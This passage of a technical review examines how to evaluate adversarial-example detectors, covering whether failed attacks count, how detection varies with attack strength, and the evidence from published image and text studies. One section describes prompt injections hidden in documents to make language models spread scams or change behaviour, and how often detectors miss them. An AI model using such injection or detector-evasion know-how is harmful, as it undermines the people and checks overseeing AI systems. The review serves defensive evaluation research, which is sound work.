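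| The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Use more steps or adjust their size |
| The image fools a substitute model but not the real target | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The search gets stuck | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues check the first two signs on ten images before running the full attack, then check the next three. They check the last one only if the attack still fails for no apparent reason. They found the third problem in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. This matters particularly in detection tests, because a researcher who drops failed adversarial examples would discard images for which the attack had found a working version.

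Fixing a flawed attack can greatly change a detector's results. The detector Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a "reject" class to the classifier, had 75% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack. But that attack stopped too early and sometimes got stuck in the reject class. With more steps and a loss that steered away from that class, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

By contrast, a classifier trained on adversarial examples kept 48% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and none of the indicators went off. Pintor and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out a better attack, since the indicators cover only known failures.

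An alarm doesn't prove that the published result is badly wrong either. For six other published defences, two versions of APGD failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on how much they could change each image. The attacks could evidently be improved, but the indicators don't measure how much further a better attack would lower the accuracy.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still complain of unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite the indicators and checked that every image they kept had reached its target class within the budget. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* makes no robustness claim for a model unless the attack passes four checks, including success at a very large budget and better results than a random change. This is a good rule,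 but the study checks only one image per model and seed.

### What to do with the diagnosis

If the attack is broken, the researcher should repair it and rerun the whole detection test, because the old detection rate was measured on images that the repaired attack might never produce. If the attack is too hard to repair, the researcher can use a different one with the same budget, provided the paper reports the substitution.

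FGSM can be weak even when it is implemented correctly. In that case, the researcher should add a stronger attack at the same budget and can keep FGSM for comparison.

If the attack is sound and the classifier resists it, the setting belongs in the results with its low success rate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes what looks like such a case. Jung and Szyller trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples after deliberately mislabelling 1% of the training images, chosen because they seemed easy to push into another class. Ordinary attacks succeeded 36.82% of the time. But on the mislabelled images whose wrong label the classifier had learned, PGD restored the true label 91.10% of the time with the same budget. PGD could clearly change this classifier's predictions, so the 36.82% is probably due more to the classifier's resistance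 than to a broken attack.

If the checks don't show whether the low success rate is due to a weak attack, I'd still report the setting, along with the checks and their results, so that someone with a better attack can try again.

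## Deciding whether failed adversarial examples count

Even a sound attack fails on some inputs, so a researcher who reports the attack setting has to decide whether to count those failures. The all-attempts detection rate includes them, and the success-only detection rate leaves them out. The gap between the two rates depends on how often the attack fails and on how much the detector's flagging rate differs between failures and successes.

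### The mixing formula

The all-attempts detection rate is the average s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₀, where s is the attack success rate, d₁ the detection rate on successes and d₀ the detection rate on failures. Subtracting it from d₁, the success-only rate, gives the effect of dropping the failures:

success-only rate − all-attempts rate = (1 − s)·(d₁ − d₀).

If the attack succeeds 95% of the time, dropping failures changes any detector's score by at most five percentage points. A detector that flags failures more often than successes scores lower when failures are dropped, because d₁ − d₀ is negative.

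AUROC mixes in the same way. Let A₁ be the probability that a random success gets a higher detector score than a random clean input, and A₀ the same probability for a random failure. Then

AUROC on all attempts = s·A₁ + (1 − s)·A₀.

This holds only if the clean inputs stay the same. If the researcher also drops the clean originals of the failed images, the comparison group changes. For detection rates, the alarm threshold must also stay the same, which it does if the researcher sets it from clean inputs alone.

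If a paper reports the attack success rate s and the detection rate d₁ on successful examples, but nothing about failures, the detection rate d₀ on those failures could be anything from 0 to 1. If s is 60% and d₁ is 80%, for instance, the detection rate over all attempts could be from 48% to 88%.

### When successes are easier to detect

Xu and colleagues tested their feature-squeezing detector separately on successful and failed adversarial examples. The detector compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy.

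| Dataset | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Clean images flagged | AUROC without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

They weren't surprised that the detector caught far fewer failed adversarial examples. If the attack hasn't changed the classifier's answer, simplifying the image usually doesn't change that answer much either, so this detector has little change to detect.

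The detection rates for failed adversarial examples are based on few images. The CIFAR-10 percentages are consistent with a test set of 543 successes and nine failures, so the 22.22% rate is two images out of nine, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 60%. The MNIST percentages are consistent with 433 successes and 65 failures, and the detector flagged 13 of those failures. The 95% confidence interval for MNIST is roughly 12% to 31%, clearly above the false positive rate of 3.98%. The MNIST result is therefore much stronger evidence that the detector flags failures more often than clean images but less often than successes.

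These counts give an all-attempts rate of 88.0% on MNIST, ten points below the success-only rate. On CIFAR-10 the all-attempts rate is 83.5%, one point below the success-only rate, because few attacks failed there.

But images that fool the classifier aren't always easy to detect. The 84.53% for CIFAR-10 is an average over eleven kinds of attack. The detector caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples, about the same as its rate on failed ones, and 55.0% of successful BIM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make larger changes than their method handles well.

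The choice also affected a comparison with MagNet, a detector built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images. Xu and colleagues adjusted their alarm thresholds so that both detectors had the same false positive rate, 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and scoring | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, successes only | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| MNIST, all attempts | 69.08% | 91.77% |
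| CIFAR-10, successes only | 61.88% | 50.46% |
| CIFAR-10, all attempts | 60.87% | 50.36% |

On MNIST, MagNet's lead over feature squeezing grows from 17 to 23 percentage points when failed adversarial examples are counted. The percentages are consistent with MagNet flagging 43 of 65 failed examples and feature squeezing flagging three. MagNet probably reacts to the alteration, whether or not it fools the classifier. Whether those 43 alarms should count in MagNet's favor depends on what the operator wants the detector to flag.

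### When failures are easier to detect

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. Smith and Gal (2018) found this in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, using a classifier of cat and dog photographs. They ran the classifier 20 times on each image, with random parts of its last layers switched off, and computed two scores from the results.

- **Predictive entropy** is high when the average of the 20 predictions is spread over both classes.
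- **Mutual information** is the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is high when individual runs are confident but disagree with each other.

An input with a high score counts as suspicious. The unattacked group contained ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise. Smith and Gal reported AUROC with and without failures, along with each attack's success rate, so the mixing formula can be solved for the AUROC of the failures alone. For mutual information under FGM (FGSM by another name) with a budget of 5, this gives

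A₀ = (0.557 − 0.563 × 0.497) / 0.437 ≈ 0.63.

The last column of the table gives this value for four of their results, assuming that the unattacked group stayed the same.

| Attack and budget | Detector score | Attack success rate | AUROC, all attempts | AUROC, successes | AUROC, failures (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, 5 | Mutual information | 56.3% | 0.557 | 0.497 | 0.63 |
| FGM, 10 | Mutual information | 54.7% | 0.529 | 0.491 | 0.57 |
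| FGM, 5 | Entropy | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.38 |
| BIM, 5 | Mutual information | 90.0% | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.68 |

Under FGM, mutual information detects adversarial examples slightly better than chance if failed ones are included. It does no better than chance on the images that fooled the classifier, so its apparent usefulness comes entirely from the failures. Under BIM, excluding failures barely changes the result because the attack failed on only one image in ten.

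Smith and Gal's account of entropy and mutual information suggests a possible reason. An attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer lowers the entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A successful FGM image may have passed through a region where the runs disagree, while a failed one may have stopped there.

They also suspected that FGM's low success rate was connected to the difficulty of detecting it, and called for further investigation. The formula rules out one possible connection, that the failures make mutual information look poor against FGM, because removing them lowers the AUROC.

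For entropy, dropping the failures raises the AUROC on the same FGM images from 0.426 to 0.465. Counting only successful examples can therefore raise or lower the AUROC depending on which score the detector uses, even when the attack, classifier and images stay the same.

### Whether a failed input is an attack at all

Xu and colleagues left failed adversarial examples out of their AUROC because they considered it unclear what a detector should output for them. Computing AUROC requires labelling every input as either attacked or clean. An attacker has altered a failed adversarial example, but the classifier still classifies it correctly.

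Suppose a bug makes an attack program return every image unchanged. A detector with a 5% false positive rate will flag 5% of these images. Counting all attempts therefore gives a detection rate of 5%, which makes the detector look very weak even though the images were never altered.

Something close to this can happen with text. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built a benchmark from four word-replacement attacks, four datasets and four classifiers. They found two main ways of assembling a test set in earlier work, and both drop failures:

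- In scenario 1, the researcher attacks one set of texts, keeps the successes and takes the clean texts from a separate set.
- In scenario 2, the researcher attacks a set of texts, keeps the successes and uses the same set as the clean texts. Many successes then appear alongside their own originals.

The four attacks had very different success rates on IMDB film reviews against a classifier based on the language model BERT. TextFooler succeeded 99% of the time, PWWS 97% and BAE 64%. TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler with a stricter rule for preserving the text's meaning, succeeded only 11% of the time.

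When Yoo and colleagues included the failed attempts, AUROC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted but changed little for the other two attacks. They note that some failed texts are nearly identical to the originals, so a low detection rate here doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is sophisticated. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.987 on successful TF-adjusted reviews. If the failures, which made up 89% of the attempts, looked exactly like clean reviews, the mixing formula would give an AUROC on all attempts of 0.11 × 0.987 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.55.

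The attack success rate can still affect results when failures are dropped. In scenario 2, an attack that rarely works leaves few attacked texts beside many clean ones. This hardly affects AUROC but can greatly lower the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are justified. For TF-adjusted on IMDB, there was about one attacked review for every nine clean ones. The detector's AUROC was almost the same as in scenario 1, at 0.986, and its detection rate was unchanged at 98.8%, but its F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. Papers that report F1 therefore need to give the ratio of attacked to clean inputs, even if they count only successes.

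### Where success ends and failure begins

To drop failed adversarial examples, a researcher needs a rule for recognising them. The usual rule for targeted attacks counts an example as failed unless the classifier gives it the label the attacker chose, and this can remove harmful inputs. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a truck as a frog, but the classifier labels it a ship. The attack missed its target, but the label is still wrong. If any wrong label does damage, the researcher should keep this image and drop only those that the classifier labels correctly.

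An attack's outcome can also vary between runs. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested typed decision models, which answer questions about an image with a structured result such as a probability, a choice or a box around an object. Their attacks add misleading text or markings, or rotate and distort the picture. They kept an attack only if it produced at least two wrong answers in up to three tries. This rule excludes an image that fools the model only once in three tries, although an attacker could send it again.

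Zeng and colleagues also required that the right answer stay the same and that the evidence for it remain visible. Excluding examples that don't meet these requirements is different from excluding failed adversarial examples, and is more like removing altered texts whose original label no longer applies.

### Whether failures reach the detector

Yoo and colleagues suggest that a test that includes failed adversarial examples "may be closer to the real world", because an attacker will probably not have access to the classifier and some attacks will fail. That is a good argument for counting failures in transfer attacks, because the attacker can't check those examples on the real classifier in advance.

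The argument for counting failed examples doesn't apply to an attacker who has a copy of the classifier. This attacker can test each image privately and submit only those that work. The failures never reach the operator's detector, so its detection rate on them doesn't matter for this attack. Many detection papers use examples generated with full access to the classifier, and scoring the detector only on successful examples matches that attacker's position better.

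Other attackers search by submitting one version after another to the real system and watching its answers. Xu and colleagues see a benefit in flagging these attackers' failed attempts, even though they leave failures out of the AUROC. The attacker needs only one success, but an operator who notices the failures can identify the client and block it before the search succeeds. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish an alarm on a failed attempt, which can be an early warning, from an alarm on a clean image, which they always count as a false positive.

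Their MNIST rates give a rough idea of what early warning could achieve. If each failed attempt independently has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm, ten attempts trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But at a false positive rate of 3.98%, ten clean images from an innocent client would also trigger at least one alarm 33% of the time. An operator would therefore have to wait for several alarms before blocking a client.

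Independence is a generous assumption, because successive versions in a search are often nearly the same image, and a detector that passes one may pass the next forty. The failures in Xu and colleagues' test were also the final outputs of attacks with full access to the classifier, not the intermediate images that an attacker would submit during a search. Including failed final images in an ordinary detection rate therefore doesn't measure early warning. A proper test would record every query and report how many the attacker made before the first alarm, or before the operator's blocking rule took effect.

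### When another model decides whether the attack worked

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow it. When a detector scans the text, it is often unclear whether the injection will work, because that depends on the model that reads the text afterwards.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors on 210 instructions hidden in documents. Some were meant to insert scams or misinformation, and others to change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it answer in another language or in code. When Biswas gave the documents to two small open models, the injections succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Qwen2.5-3B.

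For ProtectAI-v2, 38% of the missed injections and 46% of the caught ones worked on the larger model. For the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million parameters, the figures were 44% and 37%. If missed and caught attacks succeed equally often, then the detector also catches successes and failures equally often, so d₁ equals d₀ and the choice of scoring makes no difference. The detection rates implied by Biswas's results are indeed close:

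| Detector | All injections flagged | Successes on Qwen2.5-7B flagged | Successes on Qwen2.5-3B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Biswas found no evidence that the detectors mostly miss the weaker attacks, since the confidence intervals for the success rates of missed and caught attacks overlap for every detector and model. This doesn't prove that the rates are equal. For ProtectAI-v2 on the larger model, caught attacks succeeded eight percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The smallest detector caught only 11 of the 210 injections, too few for a useful comparison.

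The contrast with feature squeezing makes sense because feature squeezing measures how stable the classifier's answer is, which is closely tied to whether the attack fooled it. A prompt-injection detector doesn't have access to the language model's answer, and Biswas's other experiments suggest that it reacts mainly to harmful wording or to the surrounding text.

The same injection can also fail on one language model and work on another. The 86M detector caught 40% of the injections that worked on the larger model and 47% of those that worked on the smaller one, even though its decision on each injection was the same in both cases. A developer who sells a detector for use with many models therefore can't sort injections into successes and failures that hold for every model. The all-attempts rate is then the natural main score, provided each input contains an instruction that the detector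 ought to catch. Success-only rates are still useful to someone who has chosen a particular language model, but they have to run the test on that model.

### Attacks that leave the classifier right on purpose

Some attackers may target the detector rather than the classifier. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that they triggered the detector but the classifier still labelled them correctly. In Rusert's scenario, a website classifies posts automatically and sends those the detector flags to human moderators. If the moderators keep finding correctly labelled posts, they lose time and may stop trusting the detector.

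The attack finds a word that matters to the classifier, uses a language model to generate words that could go next to it, and tries adding them one at a time. It prioritizes additions that trigger the detector without changing the classifier's answer. Rusert tested three detectors on four datasets. The detectors' accuracy on the altered texts fell by 39 to 62 percentage points on average, depending on the detector, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate.

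In one test with 1,000 news texts, an attack raised the share flagged by a detector called FGWS from about 18% to 68.5%. The classifier was right on 673 of the 685 flagged texts. Success-only scoring would discard those 673 texts, which are nearly all the evidence of the attack. All-attempts scoring would count them as correct detections, so the successful attack would improve the detector's score.

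Rusert counts these alarms as false positives, while Xu and colleagues would presumably count them as early warnings, since someone did tamper with the texts. The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the operator blocks accounts that repeatedly trigger the detector, an attacker who triggers it on purpose will lose accounts. If each alarm only sends a harmless or already correctly classified post to a moderator, the attacker has wasted the moderator's time.

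People didn't see most of these alarms as helpful. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's and the detector's labels and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were 40 texts of each kind and only fair agreement between the annotators, but they clearly disagreed with the detector more often on RedHerring texts than on unaltered ones.

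The scoring rule can determine whether a defence looks worthwhile. Rusert proposes overruling the detector when the classifier is very confident, because RedHerring leaves that confidence high and ordinary attacks tend to lower it. With a suitable confidence cut-off, FGWS's average accuracy on RedHerring news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of successful PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. A test that counts only successful attacks would show the fall in detection but miss the improvement on RedHerring.

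### Choosing a main score

For an ordinary image or text classifier, the success-only rate is the better main score if the detector is meant to stop wrong answers, because it covers only the inputs that would otherwise do damage. A researcher can't change it by adding failed attacks, but can raise the all-attempts rate by adding clumsy ones that are easy to spot, or lower it by adding ones that barely change the input.

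The main objection to scoring a detector only on successful adversarial examples is that the score hides how often the attack worked. Evaluators can address this by reporting the attack success rate beside the detection rate, or by using a measure that counts failed examples as harmless. They don't have to count it as a mistake when the detector doesn't flag a failed example.

A related objection is that a detection rate computed only on successful attacks is unreliable when there are few of them. If an attack works on 20 images out of 1,000, one image changes the rate by five points. Including the 980 failures would give a more precise estimate, but of a different quantity. The researcher should instead attack more images or report the small count with a confidence interval. Whether to drop a setting because the attack rarely succeeds is a separate decision.

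The all-attempts rate is the better main score when the detector's job is to notice tampering, whatever the classifier does with the input. It is also better when nobody can yet tell which attempts will succeed, as with a prompt-injection detector that has to work with many language models. In both cases, the researcher should remove inputs that the attack program returned unchanged, since they contain nothing to detect, and report how many there were.

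Zeng and colleagues recently scored six defences only on valid successful attacks and separately measured the harm to clean images that the model had answered correctly. The best defence, a filter that smooths the image, intercepted 28.00% of the successful attacks on average. The search for attacks succeeded on about half of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so this score leaves out the other half. Smoothing also turned 13.89% of correct answers about an object's location into wrong ones on clean images. It may do the same on images where the attack failed, but a score based only on successful attacks can't show this.

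A researcher can avoid most of these problems by publishing four counts for each attack setting: successes flagged, successes missed, failures flagged and failures missed. Readers can then compute either detection rate and see how many images it is based on. The researcher can also report separate AUROCs for successes and failures, both computed against the same clean set. Deliberate false alarms like RedHerring's need a separate count, because an alarm on one of those texts should count against the detector, whereas an alarm on an ordinary failure may help the operator.

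## How detection changes as attacks get stronger

The four counts for an attack setting describe only one attack strength. With a larger perturbation budget, the same attack usually fools the classifier more often, but the detection rate can rise or fall.

In this literature, the "strength" of an attack can mean the size of the change it makes to the input, its success rate, or how firmly it pushes the input into the wrong class. The three often rise together, but a study that varies one doesn't necessarily vary the others.

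### Why strength can push detection either way

A larger change to an image leaves more evidence for a detector to find. One detector in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* applies a standard classifier to an image's Fourier spectrum, which shows how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. Attacks add an unusual pattern to the spectrum, and doubling every pixel change doubles that pattern. Larger changes can also leave more evidence for detectors that compare the outputs of two models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), stronger perturbations made the paired models disagree more.

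Stronger attacks can be harder to detect when a detector treats uncertainty as a sign of attack. A weak attack may leave an image just across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. A stronger one can move the image far enough into the wrong class that the classifier is as confident as it is on a clean image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how far CIFAR-10 images were from the nearest boundary. The average L2 distance was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for clean ones. A detector that flagged images close to a boundary would therefore have tended to flag the clean ones.

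Both effects could occur in a single detector. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* combines two scores. The first measures how badly a small network reconstructs the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. The second measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the image is slightly transformed, and gives more weight to images on which the classifier is uncertain. An attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer reduces that weight, so a stronger attack could in principle raise the first score while lowering the second.

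An attack that fools the classifier more often doesn't necessarily leave stronger evidence for a detector. The detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. PGD fooled the classifier more often than FGSM but raised this measure less. Attacks with the same nominal budget can also change images by different amounts. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that FGSM changed ImageNet pictures by about 11.4 in L2 distance, PGD by 8.5 and BIM by 4.5.

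In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) used a toy example with two overlapping clouds of points to separate an attack's success from how far it pushes points past the decision boundary. They ran PGD with two objectives and adjusted the budgets so that both left the classifier with 50% accuracy. The usual objective moved points into the other class's territory, while the second, which rewards uncertainty, moved them to where the classifier was least sure. A detector trained on one attack did much worse against the other. Training on the first attack gave 71% accuracy against it and 62% against the second, and training on the second gave 87% against it and 63% against the first.

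### Detectability against classifier accuracy

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, plotted detection accuracy against the classifier's accuracy under each attack. They attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 91.3% of clean test images. The attacks were FGSM and BIM with L∞ budgets from 1 to 4 out of 255, BIM with a range of L2 budgets, and DeepFool. They trained the detector on clean images and attacked copies, then tested it on equal numbers of both, so guessing would score 50%.

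Larger budgets generally lowered the classifier's accuracy and raised the detector's. The detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. Among attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts, FGSM was the easiest to detect, DeepFool was relatively hard, and BIM was in between.

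Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because Metzen and colleagues counted every attacked image in this experiment, including those that failed to fool the classifier. A detector that always flagged 95% of successes, 5% of failures and 5% of clean images would have an accuracy of 81.5% if the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Its accuracy would rise to 90.5% if the attack succeeded 90% of the time, although no successful image would have become easier to detect. Their detector probably flagged far more than 5% of the failures, because they had trained it on failures too, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Separate detection rates for successes and failures would show how much of the rise it explains.

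The detector in the plot also had the advantage of being trained on the attack it was tested against. When Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on a large budget, it generalised poorly to a small one, but training on a small budget and testing on a large one worked reasonably well. Yin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between attacks of different sizes. When they trained their detector on FGSM images from one ImageNet classifier, it was 99.5% accurate on FGSM but 62.4% accurate on BIM, which makes smaller changes. When they trained it on BIM, it was 98.3% accurate on BIM and 96.2% accurate on FGSM.

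Sometimes a weak attack looks undetectable because the detector's training failed. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues' detector did no better than guessing when trained and tested on the L2 version of BIM at a budget of 400. A detector trained on the same attack at a budget of 1,200 reached 78% on the budget-400 images, so those images did contain detectable signs of the attack.

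### Thinning out a perturbation

Roth and colleagues varied attack strength by changing the budget. They also took finished perturbations and kept each pixel change with probability q, setting the rest to zero. At q = 0.25, about a quarter of the changes remain, which roughly halves the L2 size but usually leaves the largest single change about the same.

Their detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift towards another class. Attacked images tend to shift back towards their true class, so the detector can also suggest a corrected label. At full strength, with a budget of 8/255, it flagged 95.0% of PGD images and 0.8% of clean ones on their standard CIFAR-10 classifier. As they reduced either the budget or q, the attack fooled the classifier less often and the detector flagged fewer images.

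Roth and colleagues report that, across the whole range of attack strengths, detection rose fast enough to make up for the classifier's growing errors. The classifier was usually right without help when attacks were weak, and the detector caught strong attacks and corrected the label.

Thinning varies strength cleanly, but it probably makes weak attacks look less dangerous than they are. An attacker who may change only a quarter of the pixels would choose those pixels carefully and recompute the changes, rather than delete three quarters of a finished pattern at random. The experiment with different budgets is closer to what a weak attacker would do.

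Giving an attack more computing time can also strengthen it, but the detection rate stayed nearly constant when Roth and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 at the same perturbation budget.

### Whether AutoAttack at 8/255 is too strong

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, most prominently on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, called that setting "unrealistically strong" because simple detectors catch nearly all the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled their undefended classifier every time. Their Fourier detector missed none of the attacked images when it used a random forest and only the image, and it missed 0.33% when it used the classifier's internal layers.

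DeepFool and C&W also fooled the classifier every time, but the image-only detector flagged only 47% of the DeepFool images and 57% of the C&W images. Assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published F1 scores imply that it also flagged about 42% of clean images in the DeepFool test and 56% in the C&W test, so it could barely distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

The difference grew with image size. When Lorenz and colleagues enlarged their ImageNet pictures from 32 to 64 and then 128 pixels a side, the same detector's miss rate for AutoAttack fell from 11% to 4% and then 0.7%, while its miss rate for DeepFool stayed at about 50%. AutoAttack may change every pixel by up to 8/255, so a larger picture gives the detector more altered pixels to examine, whereas DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary.

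These results are a good reason not to test a detector only on AutoAttack at 8/255, since even a simple detector can get a nearly perfect score. They are a weaker objection to RobustBench, which measures how often a classifier without a detector can be fooled within the perturbation budget. An adversarial example counts as fooling the classifier whether or not a detector would catch it.

The budget is also an upper limit, so an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 8/255 may change it by only 1/255. AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors or to keep its changes well below the limit, so its images show what happens when an attacker uses the budget carelessly. Redgrave and Czajka found that people can often see changes of this size too, but spotting them, whether by detector or by eye, doesn't protect against an attacker who makes smaller ones.

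Some researchers already use a smaller budget. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a study of transfer attacks, tested a recent detector called EPS-AD. The detector's average AUROC was 0.94 at 8/255 and 16/255 but notably lower at 4/255, which is partly why the study used 4/255 as its main budget. The smaller budget makes the test harder for detectors, but results at a single budget still don't show how detection changes with attack strength.

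### When several attacks have to be caught at once

Detection also tends to improve with the budget in a harsher test by Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, 2023). They attacked each image in several ways, dropped the failed attempts, and counted a detection only if the detector flagged every remaining version. One of the detectors, NSS, uses statistical regularities of natural images.

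On CIFAR-10, against four versions of PGD under L1 (the sum of all pixel changes), the AUROC of NSS rose with every increase in the budget, from 0.485 at a budget of 5 to 0.635 at 20 and 0.761 at 40. Under L2 it rose from 0.483 at a budget of 0.125 to 0.826 at 2. NSS was no better than chance against the smallest changes and moderately good against the largest.

The pattern didn't hold under L1 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where AUROC fell from 0.402 to 0.356 as the budget rose from 5 to 15, then rose to 0.431 at 40. The scoring rule may contribute to the dip. At a small budget, perhaps only one of the four attacks on an image succeeds, so the detector has one version to catch, while at a larger budget it may have to catch all four.

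Granese and colleagues trained the NSS detector on PGD images with a budget of 0.03125. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, with the same three families of attack at each budget, its AUROC rose from 0.830 at 0.03125 to 0.973 at 0.25, then fell to 0.825 at 0.5. The largest budget is 16 times the training budget, and a detector trained on small changes may not recognise ones that look so different.

### Why undetected successes can peak in the middle

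The undetected success rate is the attack success rate, s, times the share of successes that the detector misses, m. If a larger budget raises s and lowers m, their product can rise at first and then fall. It rises as long as s grows by a larger factor than m shrinks.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) showed such a peak in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* for ADA, a detector that checks whether the activity in a classifier's hidden layers is typical of the predicted class. The undetected success rate of an oblivious C&W attack on CIFAR-10 peaked at about 13%, at a middle strength. The peak was about 25% for a version of C&W designed both to fool the classifier and to evade ADA. That version fooled the classifier almost every time, so ADA still caught roughly three quarters of its images at the attacker's best strength.

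Miller and colleagues used this to criticise an earlier review, which had depicted attack success as rising steadily with strength and called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. The review argued that an attacker wants the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if the detector relies on the classifier's confidence, and that a good detector would use other evidence. Both sides can be right, because the effect of a stronger attack depends on the detector. It helps the attacker against a detector that flags only uncertain answers, but is usually a mistake against a Fourier detector.

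*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* gives enough figures to show detection peaking on CIFAR-10 as attacks get stronger. The first three result columns below are its published results for the image-only detector. The share of clean images flagged is calculated from its F1 scores, again assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Budget | Attack success rate | Successes missed | Undetected success rate | Clean images flagged (implied) | Undetected success rate at 5% false positives (rough estimate) |
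|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% | 41% | 11% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 41% | 37% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 28% | 27% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4% | 0% |

Between 0.5/255 and 1/255, the attack success rate quadruples and the miss rate halves, so their product, the undetected success rate, doubles. Between 1/255 and 2/255, the attack success rate less than doubles and the miss rate falls by more than three quarters, so the undetected success rate falls by more than half. A test at 8/255 alone would have given an undetected success rate of zero.

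The published peak of 11.3% is too favourable to the detector, because at 1/255 the detector also flagged about 41% of clean images, ten times as many as at 8/255. Few operators could accept that many false alarms. The last column gives estimates for a threshold strict enough to flag only 5% of clean images at every budget. These assume that the detector's scores for clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with the same spread, which is a crude approximation for a random forest. The peak stays at 1/255 but more than triples, to about 37%. The exact figure isn't reliable, but the direction of the change is clear, because a stricter threshold can only increase the number of misses.

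### Where the peak is, and whether there is one

The budget at which the undetected success rate peaks depends on how easily the classifier is fooled. On ImageNet in the same study, AutoAttack still succeeded 96.9% of the time at 0.5/255, so reducing the budget barely lowered its success rate against the classifier. The undetected success rate for the image-only detector was 28.0% at 2/255, 43.6% at 1/255 and 40.7% at 0.5/255. For the detector that used the classifier's internal layers, the rate was highest at the smallest budget, where it reached 38.1%. Even smaller budgets would make little sense for ordinary image files, which store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, because saving the image would round the changes away.

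The peak can also be at a larger budget. For small pictures of celebrities' faces, sorted by hair colour, Lorenz and colleagues found that the undetected success rate was highest at 4/255 for the image-only detector (about 37%) and at 2/255 for the version that used internal layers (about 32%). The worst budget can therefore depend on the detector, even for one classifier and one attack.

The undetected success rate doesn't always peak at intermediate attack strengths. If detection improves quickly enough as attacks get stronger, as Roth and colleagues report for their detector and label correction together, the combined system may have no conspicuous weak point there. If a detector gets worse as the attack goes deeper into the wrong class, s and m both rise, so the undetected success rate keeps rising too.

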